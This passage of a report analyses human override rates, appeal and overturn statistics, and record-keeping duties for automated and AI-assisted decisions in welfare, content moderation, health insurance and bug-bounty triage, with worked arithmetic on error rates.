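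Any effect may also fade. Riley cites research in which tools that did reduce jail populations lost some of that effect, sometimes within months. A company that measures its override rate only in the month after launch could get a misleading figure.

### Why the rates differ

| Setting | What the tool does | How often staff depart | What a departure requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Assigns a profile | 0.58% of profiles | A written justification that the ministry can check |
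| Allegheny hotline | Shows a score and flags the highest risks | 23% of cases that should have had a flag were not investigated | A supervisor's approval, if the case has a flag |
| Douglas County | Shows a score after an initial decision | No comparable rate, but only two decisions changed to fit a score | Nothing |
| University security centre | Drafts a report | 33% of verdicts | An edit to the draft |

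Effort explains much of the contrast between Poland and the security centre. A Polish counsellor could accept a profile without further work but had to write a justification to change it, whereas a security analyst had to file a report either way. Deleting a recommended action could save work, and analysts did this in 34 tickets. They never added an action that the companion had not recommended. In Beck's experiment, extra work discouraged people from correcting an AI system, and these figures suggest that effort matters in working systems too. If nearly all overrides reduce the work staff have to do, a company has reason to be suspicious.

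Requiring staff to give reasons can still be worthwhile, because the reasons show why they disagreed. Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason when they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance, and Rambjer could use these records to distinguish overrides prompted by poor predictions from those prompted by different aims. A committee also had to approve placing anyone in that programme when the recommendation was for something else. Such a rule probably prevents some bad overrides and some good ones, and the number of overrides alone can't show which it prevents more often.

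Information matters as much as effort. Allegheny's workers could compare the score with the family's records, and the security analysts could inspect screenshots of the searches behind the companion's draft. A reviewer who sees only a verdict and a confidently worded summary has little basis for disagreeing. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish staff under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training staff to resist automation bias addresses only some of these influences, and it won't help a counsellor who has four minutes per interview.

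The override rate also depends on how much authority the tool has. When a tool closes items automatically instead of only advising, staff make no decision that could be counted as agreeing or disagreeing with it. Suppose staff read all 1,000 of an AI system's recommendations and override 50, or 5%. If the company instead lets the system close 500 of those items by itself, including 10 that staff would have overridden, staff override 40 of the remaining 500, or 8%. The higher rate makes oversight look more active, although 10 more errors go uncorrected.

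### Neither a high rate nor a low one proves good oversight

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, each with two possible answers, and 100 are wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation removes an error, and overriding a correct one adds an error. If staff override *o* recommendations and *k* of those were wrong, 100 + *o* − 2*k* errors remain.

| How staff behave | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors left |
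|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely override, always correctly | 6 | 6 | 94 |
| Override selectively | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Override at random | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| Override often and catch every error | 330 | 100 | 230 |

The first team overrides at about the Polish rate, and all its overrides are correct, but it leaves nearly all the system's errors in place. The second and third teams override at the same rate as each other but have opposite effects. The fourth corrects every error the system makes but introduces so many new ones that the total more than doubles. If the system had made only six errors, the first team's six overrides would have corrected all of them.

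This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which isn't true of closed security reports. If the recommendations are closures, the team that overrides at random reopens 100 reports, recovers ten real flaws and wastes 90 readings. At half an hour each, that is 4.5 hours of wasted reading per flaw. If missing a real flaw is ten times as bad as rereading a worthless report, reopening a closure is worthwhile when it has more than a one in 11 chance of being right. Bail is different because a wrong override can jail someone who would have returned to court, or release someone who commits another crime. The finding that most judges override badly is therefore a weak argument against letting analysts reopen reports, but a stronger one against letting them close reports that the AI system recommended keeping open.

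A company that wants to learn whether its overrides help needs to check a sample of both the recommendations staff accepted and those they rejected. The person checking should not see the AI system's verdict or the analyst's. In the university's security centre, this check would start with the 38 all-clears.

### Departures that begin with an objection

Staff can override a recommendation without any input from the person affected. Allegheny's hotline workers and Douglas County's teams used the report, the call and existing records to decide whether to investigate, before the family had a chance to respond. The university's analysts handled alerts about devices whose owners might never learn of the alerts.

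Poland's system gave unemployed people no right to challenge a profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch, job centre staff sometimes adjusted decisions to fit what the person expected. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some people also filed formal complaints. The 0.58% rate doesn't separate changes that followed a complaint from those a counsellor made unprompted. If an adjustment depended on how sympathetic the counsellor was, people who knew what to ask for probably did better than those who didn't know they had a profile.

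Swedish jobseekers have a stronger position. Caseworkers must let them state and justify any disagreement, and then decide whether those reasons change the assessment. A caseworker can also correct the facts the algorithm used and run it again. Jobseekers can book another meeting at any time, probably with a different caseworker, so they can in effect ask for a second opinion. But a jobseeker who still refuses a programme can face a sanction.

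Virginia's risk tool requires an interview with the defendant in jail, so the process can go wrong before the tool produces a score. Pretrial officers told Riley that some guards don't pass on the offer of an interview, or describe it so poorly that people decline. A judge's later override is of little use to defendants who never got to supply the facts, and a public defender said that courts can hold a note about their lack of cooperation against them.

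Override counts would be a better measure of contestability if organisations recorded what prompted each override. HackerOne is well placed to do this, because a researcher's comment on an automatic closure brings in a human reader. It could publish how often these readers reopen a report, separately from how often its analysts depart from an agent's assessment unprompted. If analysts rarely disagreed with the agents unprompted but often did after a comment, researchers would be catching errors that routine review had missed.

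## What appeal statistics show about errors and remedies

Large online platforms in the EU have to publish how many people complain about their moderation decisions and how often the complaints succeed. Security teams publish almost no such data, so most of the evidence on appeals comes from social media platforms. An appeal helps only if somebody files it, a reviewer accepts it and the organisation carries out the result. Most people never file one, and some who win get no remedy.

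### Nearly 50 million reversals

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of these disputes probably concern company rules rather than the law, because 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms.

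Platforms have had to report in a common format since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the figures from the first reports in that format, which cover the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision at least in part in 39.1% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

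Reversal rates vary widely around the average. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions people complained about, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube's rate may be lower than TikTok's because it makes better decisions, reviews complaints more strictly or receives more unfounded ones. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in those six months, roughly one for every five complaints it handled. Facebook reported no such suspensions in the previous half-year.

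The appeal rate is harder to measure. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million moderation decisions that eight social networks logged in the second half of 2025. In Maynard's figures, the four with the most complaints (TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram) handled about 37.7 million complaints, or six for every 100 decisions in the log. The true appeal rate is lower, because some complaints come from people who wanted a post removed, and the log doesn't cover decisions to leave posts alone. The log is also unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in every platform's data, and X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days.

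### The same share restored, with overturn rates of 94% and 12%

The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the organisation changed its decision. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that reading this as an error rate can be misleading. The table covers posts removed in the first half of 2025.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored, per 100 complaints | Restored, per 100 removals |
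|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94 | 2.5 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14 | 55 | 7.6 |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 9.5 | 35 | 3.3 |

Judged by overturn rates, Facebook's cybersecurity removals look eight times as unreliable as its hate speech removals. Yet Facebook restored the same share of posts in both categories. The difference lies in how many people complained. People whose posts Facebook removes as hateful seem to object readily, with or without a good case, while few people contest a cybersecurity removal unless it is plainly wrong. (The rates are approximate, because some complaints concern posts that Facebook removed earlier.)

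None of these columns gives the error rate, because nobody rechecked the decisions that people didn't appeal. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 decisions, people appeal 1,000 of them and the platform reverses 390. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.39%, if the other 99,000 decisions were all correct, to 99.39%, if they were all wrong. In general, if people appeal a share *a* of decisions and win a share *v* of those appeals, the error rate lies between *av* and *av* + 1 − *a*, assuming that the reviewers are always right. The width of that range is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of decisions that people appeal. For Facebook's removals, the range runs from 3.3% to 94%.

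The top of that range is implausible. If people appeal wrong decisions at least as readily as correct ones, unappealed decisions can't be wrong more often than appealed ones. In the example, that lowers the upper limit from 99.39% to 39%. The assumption is usually sensible, but it fails if the people with the best cases don't know they can appeal or have given up on the company.

Companies often cite the bottom of the range of possible error rates. TikTok (2026) defended the accuracy of its moderation by stating that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide in the last three months of 2025. That is compatible with reversing 46% of appealed decisions. If people appeal 10% of removals and win 46% of those appeals, the platform restores 4.6% of what it removes. The actual error rate is then at least 4.6% and could be higher.

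Meta publishes a similar figure for automated decisions, the share of items its software acted on that Meta later restored. For Facebook and Instagram together, it was 4.1%. Meta calls this only a rough indicator of accuracy, since some restorations don't correct an error and some errors never lead to a restoration. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. The software may be worse at Italian than at Slovenian, or Italians may complain more. Every language has a rate above 4.1%, probably because the overall figure also covers the roughly 105 million accounts that software closed, few of which Meta restored.

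### Rechecking what nobody appealed

A small random check narrows the range of possible error rates far more than voluntary appeals do. In the example, suppose staff reread 1,000 of the 99,000 uncontested decisions and find 20 wrong. The overall error rate is then about 2.4%, with an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 3.4%. If they reread only 100 and find two wrong, the range is 0.6% to 7.4%. At half an hour per security report, the smaller check would take 50 hours and reduce the uncertainty from 99 percentage points to about seven.

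Meta audits random samples of decisions by its software and its moderators, but its report uses the overturn rate as the accuracy indicator, not the results of those audits. Under the common format introduced in 2025, platforms also report the precision and recall of their automated moderation, as Maynard explains in a guide to the data. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were correct. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught. Appeals against removals can't measure recall, because measuring it requires someone to look for violations among the posts the software left up. Similarly, a security team would have to reread closed reports to learn what share of real flaws its AI system passes to a human.

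An accuracy figure depends on which decisions were rechecked. TikTok's software made 93.8% of its enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). If TikTok rechecked a random sample, about one automated decision in 40 was wrong. If it counted every unchallenged removal as correct, the figure misses errors that nobody challenged, as does the share of videos restored. The method of checking matters more as people make fewer of the first decisions. Social Media Today (2026) reports that software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026, and that the number of its moderators for the EU had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

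A company could also make appeals easier for a random half of its users to learn how often the extra appeals succeed. Suppose a one-click button raises the share of decisions they appeal from 1% to 5%, and the overturn rate drops from 39% to 15%. Appeals then correct 0.75% of decisions instead of 0.39%. The extra appeals cover 4% of all decisions and overturn 0.36% of all decisions, so about 9% of them succeed. The lower overturn rate would make the company's decisions look more accurate, although the decisions had not changed.

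### Complaints about what stays up

Someone who reports a threatening post that the platform leaves up is in much the same position as a researcher whose report ranks too low. In both cases the organisation does nothing, and the harm they warned about can continue. Facebook's figures for early 2025 list complaints about posts left up as a separate category.

| What the person disputes | Complaints | Share that changed the decision |
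|---|---|---|
| A post's removal | 2,253,559 | 35% |
| A post's demotion, except after a fact-check | 219,408 | 56% |
| A post's demotion after a fact-check | 207,579 | 4% |
| An account's closure | 3,802,328 | 23% |
| A post left up after a report | 1,942,363 | 10% |
| An advert or other business content left up | 306,193 | 0.3% |
| Content left up after a legal notice | 6,296 | 43% |

On Facebook, people who appeal to get their own posts restored win more than three times as often as people who appeal to have someone else's post taken down. Facebook may make fewer mistakes when it leaves posts up than when it removes them, or people may report posts that offend them but break no rule. Reviewers may be more reluctant to remove a post than to restore one. The overturn rates alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

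The figures for legal notices are close to those in the 1% example. Ordinary users sent Facebook about 654,000 notices that content was illegal, infringing, defamatory or a breach of privacy. Facebook removed or restricted something in response to about 19% of them and took no action on some 527,000. It received 6,296 complaints, equal to only 1.2% of that number, and 43% of them succeeded. By the same arithmetic as before, Facebook was wrong to take no action on between 0.5% and 99% of those notices. Checking a few hundred of them at random would give a better estimate of the error rate than all the complaints do.

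Demotion is the closest equivalent to a ranking decision with published appeal figures. Excluding fact-checked posts, Facebook demoted about 1.2 million posts, and software made all but 26 of those decisions. People contested roughly 18% of the demotions, and Facebook lifted more than half of those. That is a poor record for automated ranking, and it omits posts that rank low without a formal demotion, because the people who wrote them have no decision to dispute.

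Complaints can also fail before anyone considers them. *Report Appeals*, from the blogging company Automattic, covers appeals from people unhappy with the outcome of their earlier reports. Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid. An overturn rate that counted only decided appeals would be based on two cases. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested how large platforms handled reports, complaints and outside disputes between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies. KPMG (2026) compared the independent audits that platforms must commission and found that the auditors' negative opinions were concentrated on content moderation duties, including complaint handling.

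### When outsiders look at the same posts

An internal overturn rate measures how often a company reverses its own decisions. Outside bodies provide a more independent check, and the most useful data come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). In the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes. It reversed the platform's decision in 1,714 and upheld it in 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%.

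The centre reversed 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up. People who wanted a post removed therefore succeeded more often than people who wanted their posts restored, whereas Facebook's own figures show the opposite.

These reversal rates depend largely on who brings the disputes. Three civil society groups supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its disputes, most of which were about posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. Hate speech made up about two-thirds of the reviewed cases about content left up, and the centre reversed 70% of those decisions. It reversed about 47% of the other decisions to leave content up, a lower rate than for removals.

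These groups know the rules and look for posts that break them, so their success doesn't show how often platforms mishandle an ordinary report. Facebook's data on first reports show how much expertise matters. Notices from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations approved by national regulators, led to action in 317 of 401 cases (79%), compared with 19% of notices from other users. A security team could expect similar results if established researchers filed most of the appeals it received.

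Overturn rates are more useful for showing which way a system errs. On restricted goods such as drugs and weapons, the centre reversed 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. That pattern suggests the platforms apply the rule too strictly. On hate speech, it reversed 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave posts up. Making the filter stricter would correct some errors and add others, so the platforms need to get better at distinguishing hate speech from permitted posts.

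In Maynard's figures, all outside bodies together ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. That total doesn't separate out default decisions, in which the user wins because the platform didn't supply the material needed for review. Adding the Appeals Centre's default decisions to its reviewed cases would raise its overturn rate from 59% to 88%. The European Commission's count for the first half of 2025, which covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, puts the overturn rate at 52% of closed cases.

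Users submitted only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the low number, because the Appeals Centre charges users nothing. The centre says platforms don't clearly tell users that outside bodies exist. The wait may also put people off, because the centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, while Meta's median time for deciding an internal complaint was 0.9 hours.

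### Winning without a remedy

A platform that reverses its own decision can restore a post at once, but it can ignore the decisions of an outside body, which aren't binding. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, measures how often platforms end up handling content as it recommended. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, puts the rate at 64.9% overall, near 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in getting platforms to cooperate.

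That measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean users got what they wanted. User Rights therefore also counts how often the complainant's post came back or the reported content came down. This happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms.

Other sources give very different figures for Meta. Meta said in its Facebook report for the first half of 2025 that it received 491 outside decisions, 295 of them against it, and implemented 32%. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that in cases where Meta responded, it had carried out around half of the Appeals Centre's decisions up to August 2025. Leaving out cases without a response raises the rate. If a company answers 40% of decisions and carries out half of those, its rate is 50% by this measure and 20% if silence counts as a refusal.

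The Appeals Centre sent more than 1,000 decisions to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube for the three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a Champions League match in March 2026. The centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the comments stayed online.

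Some complainants get a remedy without a ruling. In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform changed its decision early in the proceedings, when it could see the complainant's explanation. The rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. One possible reason the internal complaint didn't produce the same result is that the reviewer never got the explanation. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process limits the explanations and evidence users can provide.

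Facebook removed an artistic nude photo posted by a photographer in Czechia, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules required. The photographer went to the Appeals Centre in December 2025, won, and got the photo back in March 2026. A reviewer who knew to check for the blurring could have settled the case in seconds.

Internal appeals help far more people than appeals to outside bodies, even though a smaller share of them succeed. Platforms reversed 17.7 million of their own decisions in the second half of 2025, while outside bodies ruled against them 6,641 times. A company that wants to correct as many mistakes as possible should start with its internal reviews. Outside bodies matter most for the mistakes that those reviews fail to correct.

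### Refused treatments

Health insurance has some of the highest overturn rates. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, which is publicly funded health cover for older and disabled Americans. In 2023, they refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part.

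This shows that between 9.6% and 98% of the refusals were either mistaken or based on incomplete paperwork from the patient or doctor. Doctors may appeal only when they are confident, and an appeal may succeed because they send a document that was missing the first time. KFF's totals don't separate refusals that software recommended from those that staff made without it, so they can't show whether automation made wrong refusals more common.

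### 120 disputed vulnerabilities

Among public security records, CVE records have the best count of disputes. In January 2026, runZero searched the CVE program's archive for records tagged "disputed" and records the program had rejected after a dispute.

| Year in the identifier | Records | Still marked disputed | Rejected after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
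| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

For each of these years, fewer than one record in 200 was ever marked disputed. The program rejected about 12% of the disputed records for 2023, 44% for 2024 and 13% for 2025. The 2025 figures may still rise, since some of those records were only days old when runZero counted them.

Tod Beardsley, who wrote the analysis and sits on the CVE Program's board, offers three possible explanations for the low numbers. Filing a dispute may be so much trouble that only very annoyed people do it. The organisations that issue identifiers may suppress disputes before they become visible, a suggestion Beardsley makes half in jest, or most records may be basically sound.

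The archive can't settle the question, partly because it misses two kinds of dispute. When a numbering authority refuses to issue an identifier, there may be no record to mark, so the four-month argument over curl doesn't appear in these totals. If the parties agree on a correction, the record may never need a tag. The explanation that the records are sound is also less convincing for severity scores than for whether flaws exist. Feng and colleagues found published scores that contradicted each other, and such disagreements can persist without anyone filing a dispute.

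The CVE Program could test Beardsley's explanations by publishing how many disputes people file and rechecking a random sample of undisputed records. If people file thousands and only about a hundred records a year get a tag, the program is either settling the rest or dismissing them. If they file few and the sample contains many mistakes, filing is probably too difficult. Few disputes and few mistakes would suggest that the records are mostly sound.

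Bug bounty platforms don't appear to publish how often researchers contest a closure, how often a platform reopens a report, or how often mediation changes a company's decision. Any mediation figures from HackerOne would also miss some errors, because newcomers can't request mediation if HackerOne wrongly closes their first valid report.

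## Records: what must be kept for a challenge to work

Someone reviewing a closed security report may not need records, because they can test the software again. They can't check a low rank this way. Once the queue has changed, nobody can tell what was ahead of a report, or why, unless the organisation kept a log of what the system received, what it decided, on what grounds, and who changed the decision.

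| What to keep | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The report as submitted, with attachments | Whether the system read everything the researcher sent |
| The version of the model, its instructions and the company's rules | Which other decisions may share the same fault |
| The score or verdict, and the grounds for it | Which fact to dispute |
| The earlier reports the system compared or merged it with, as they stood then | Whether both describe the same flaw |
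| The queue at that moment | What ranked higher, and whether staff could have reached the report |
| Every human approval or change, with the time | Whether a person decided, and what they had seen |

If the log gives the time of every arrival, score change and exit, the company can rebuild the queue for any moment without storing copies of it. Text and screenshots also take up little space. At 10 megabytes per report, Microsoft's 10,000 reports a month would come to 3.6 terabytes over three years, which fits on one hard drive. Social networks would have to spend more on storage, because they would need to keep the videos they remove.

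Model versions are harder to keep. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommend that agencies be able to reproduce a challenged decision, so that the same inputs give the same output. A language model may not do this even if nothing has changed, as HackerOne found when GPT-5.5 gave two verdicts on one input. A company that rents its model also can't stop the supplier from withdrawing it, so it should save the original output rather than rely on reproducing it.

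Ordinary software logs also leave out much of what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording who had authority at each step, when a person checked the system, how anyone corrected a mistake and who made the final decision. The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and a legal case against Air Canada, so it doesn't show that such records improve reviews. Any log should record when staff agree with the AI as well as when they disagree. If it records only disagreement, staff will have a reason to avoid disagreeing, as in Poland's job centres.

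### One disputed duplicate, with and without a log

Take HackerOne's two SQL injections again. An AI system matches the report about the orders address with the earlier one about user records, and an analyst approves the match. Four months later, engineers fix the first flaw. The second researcher finds that the attack on the orders address still works, and objects to the match.

With a full log, the reviewer can open both reports as they stood on the day of the match. The recorded grounds for the match are "same website, same type of flaw, same root cause", with no comparison of addresses. The reviewer also sees in the log that the analyst approved the match from a summary, without opening the earlier report. The reviewer splits the two reports, sends the second flaw to an engineer and searches for other matches in which the same version of the system ignored the address. Some of those matches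 may also be hiding flaws, without anyone having objected.

Without the log, the reviewer can still test the orders address and get it repaired, so users are no worse off once it is fixed. The payment is harder to settle. Since the match, staff may have rewritten the earlier report's title and added comments, and its author may have mentioned the orders address in a message that no longer exists. The company could run its current model on the two reports, but the result may differ from the old model's. The reviewer also has no way to find the other bad matches.

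### Winning because the evidence is missing

Reviewers of social media disputes often lack even the first item in the table. When Appeals Centre Europe accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. In the year to March 2026, it made 7,378 default decisions, 72% of all its decisions.

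The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and received the content it needed to decide in fewer than 150 of them. About two-thirds of decisions on removed posts were defaults. The share was lower for posts left up, about a third, partly because the centre can follow the link the user supplied and look at the post. A researcher who keeps a copy of their own report has a similar advantage, although the copy won't show them the report that theirs supposedly duplicates.

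Platforms give several reasons for not supplying content. In suspension cases, the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms reply that they can't locate it, even when the user has provided all the details the platform agreed were enough. Others send only the text of the user's profile, or claim that suspensions for repeatedly sharing suspect content aren't covered by the law on outside disputes, which the centre rejects.

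According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube objected on privacy grounds, arguing that the centre lacked the safeguards needed to receive user data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube began to send content, so the objection was a reason to negotiate safeguards, not to withhold content permanently.

Some of the missing material probably exists, but Eder and colleagues explain that platforms with separate internal systems can struggle to trace a decision from start to finish or compile an account's history. An Austrian dispute body said that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. In User Rights cases where the platform was expected to supply the restricted content, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant.

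A user who wins by default can still end up with nothing, because the ruling isn't binding. The Appeals Centre often doesn't hear whether the platform has acted on it. Eder and colleagues point out that a well-reasoned decision can help someone judge whether to go to court. A default decision doesn't help with this because it includes no finding on whether the platform was wrong.

The platform has some reason to doubt that the user deserved to win. In the few suspension cases where the centre saw the content, it agreed with the platform about 65% of the time. If the other cases were similar, about two in three default wins went to people whose suspensions were justified.

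Two TikTok cases show how the content helps in deciding a challenge. A Dutch user challenged a suspension for promoting violence. TikTok supplied the post, which praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the centre upheld the suspension. A Romanian user challenged a suspension for hate speech, but the post did not degrade anyone in a protected group. The centre recommended restoring it and removing the strike against the account, and TikTok did so.

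Making defaults binding would give platforms a strong reason to keep records, but it would also restore the accounts of some scammers. In security, a milder rule would work. A company that can't produce the record behind a closure could be required to send the report to an engineer as if it were new, and to restore the researcher's reputation points until the engineer decides. A false report could then take up at most half an hour of an engineer's time.

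### What the law makes organisations keep

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general logging law. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the same of organisations using the systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the start dates, postponed this year, are now December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I.

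These duties apply to some queues. The European Commission's *Essential Services* treats a system as high-risk if it prioritises people for limited hours of home care, or picks out life-threatening emergencies among calls waiting for an answer. Such a system will need logs, but Article 12 doesn't require them to include an applicant's rank, the applications ranked higher, or the number that staff could handle that day. An agency could record every score and still be unable to show why it never reached a particular application.

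The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The same list would be a good start for a log of merged duplicate reports, since that software also searches a collection for a match. The duty doesn't cover triage on bug bounty platforms or content moderation, though, because Annex III lists neither.

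Claimants also have no right to the log under these articles. They can demand an explanation under Article 86, but the agency writes it, and a court or regulator would have to compare it with the log. Claimants can also use the GDPR to request their own personal data, possibly including a score, but not other people's applications.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. People can bring a dispute to the Appeals Centre up to six months after the platform's decision, so a platform that deleted its logs at six months could lose the evidence before the centre asked for it. MITRE ruled on the curl bug more than six months after curl had fixed it. A better rule would be to keep each log until the deadline for appeals has passed and any open dispute has ended.

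Data protection law can limit record-keeping. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* includes an exception to the six-month minimum where other law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. Security records can also be sensitive. The shop researcher's evidence is a screenshot of a stranger's order, and a log of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. A company can blur the customer's details once an engineer has confirmed the flaw, and limit who can open the rest of the record. The appliedAI Institute advises organisations to define who can access logs and under what conditions, which is easier to do before a dispute starts.

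US federal agencies have older duties. The Federal Records Act requires them to document their decisions well enough to protect the rights of people directly affected. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records, with exceptions such as trade secrets and personal privacy. That law covers only existing records, so a request for yesterday's queue fails if nobody saved it. Landau and colleagues add that contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

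Public-record requests can expose a bad ranking. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) cites Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which police used to rank people by predicted risk of involvement in violence. Requests for records led to an audit that found flaws, and the city ended the program. Neither US law applies to a private company such as HackerOne.

### Who can read the agent's reasoning

HackerOne already produces much of what a good log needs, but the researcher sees almost none of it. According to its guide to the triage service, HackerOne's human analysts see the agent's checks and suggested actions next to each report. Companies see the recommendation, the main factors behind it and the likely duplicates. When an agent tries to reproduce a flaw, a tab called "Agent log" lists the tools it used and the reason for each step. HackerOne states that researchers don't see the recommendations.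 At most, they get a closing comment that AI may have helped to write.

The researcher is often best placed to notice a mistake in that reasoning. If the agent opened the wrong address, got a login page and concluded that the orders were protected, the researcher could point out the mistake in one sentence. Showing them that step would reveal nothing about anyone else's report.

Duplicates need more care because the earlier report may describe an unrepaired flaw. Showing the researcher the matching details does little harm if the match is right, since they already know about that flaw, but if it is wrong, the full report would reveal a second one. A company could avoid this by showing only which details agree. "Type of flaw: same. Address: different" would give the researcher in the SQL injection example a strong ground for appeal without revealing the other address. A reviewer with access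 to both reports could then decide the appeal.

The risk that people will game the system is a good reason to withhold its general instructions, but a weak reason to withhold the result of a test on the researcher's own evidence.

Records can also be split between companies. If HackerOne's agent wrongly closes a report, Elastic has no analysis of its own, because its system never receives the report. When Elastic tries to reproduce a flaw, it uses virtual machines that delete themselves after 30 minutes. That is sensible for security, but the test's output and the software version have to be saved elsewhere before then, because a later reviewer will need them.

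### Testing a decision with altered inputs

Even a complete log contains only the reasons the system gave, and a score may depend on something else. Stewart proposes letting the affected person change the input and see how the score changes. In one example, a hiring system scores a 58-year-old engineer at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

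Under the proposal, a person has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to request access, and can then try up to 50 altered versions. The organisation must run them on the model version that made the decision and keep its logs for three years. If it no longer has that version, the presumption favours the person. The person can see scores and percentile ranks, but not the model's code or anyone else's data.

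Any of four results would be grounds for an appeal:

- The change reverses the decision.
- It moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the rank by more than five points when the person was within ten points of the cut-off.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The two rules about rank make this one of the few proposals that suit a queue. They also require a record of the other scores in the queue, because nobody can calculate a percentile without them. An obvious first use of such a test in security is to run the same report with only the researcher's reputation changed. This would show whether an AI system favours well-known researchers, a question that Zheng and colleagues had to leave open for human reviewers.

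Random variation is a serious problem. Stewart estimates, from informal tests, that rewording an input without changing its meaning typically moves its rank by two to five percentile points. In the queue of 100 reports where staff read 20, that could move the report in 22nd place into the top 20. If each such rewording had a 5% chance of doing this, someone who tried 50 would have a 92% chance of at least one success and could appeal because of a chance result. The test should therefore run the original and the altered version several times each and compare the averages.

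Stewart argues that 50 attempts per decision are too few to map a complex model. Stewart adds that tests for housing discrimination, in which trained testers pose as applicants, have not led to widespread gaming since they began in 1968. But a spammer needs only one wording that gets a fabricated report past the model. Stewart also suggests a limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, which would stop spammers but is hard to reconcile with 50 per decision. For fraud detection, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests. Security triage needs something similar, such as an independent tester who tries a fixed set of edits to a report and discloses only whether the result changed.

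A fixed set would also cost less. Elastic spends about $2 on AI triage for a typical report, so 50 runs would cost $100. In Contrast Security's example, half an hour of an engineer's time cost about $36, so for a single disputed closure, having the engineer read the report would be cheaper than 50 runs. Ten runs would cost $20 and could reveal a fault that affects many other reports.

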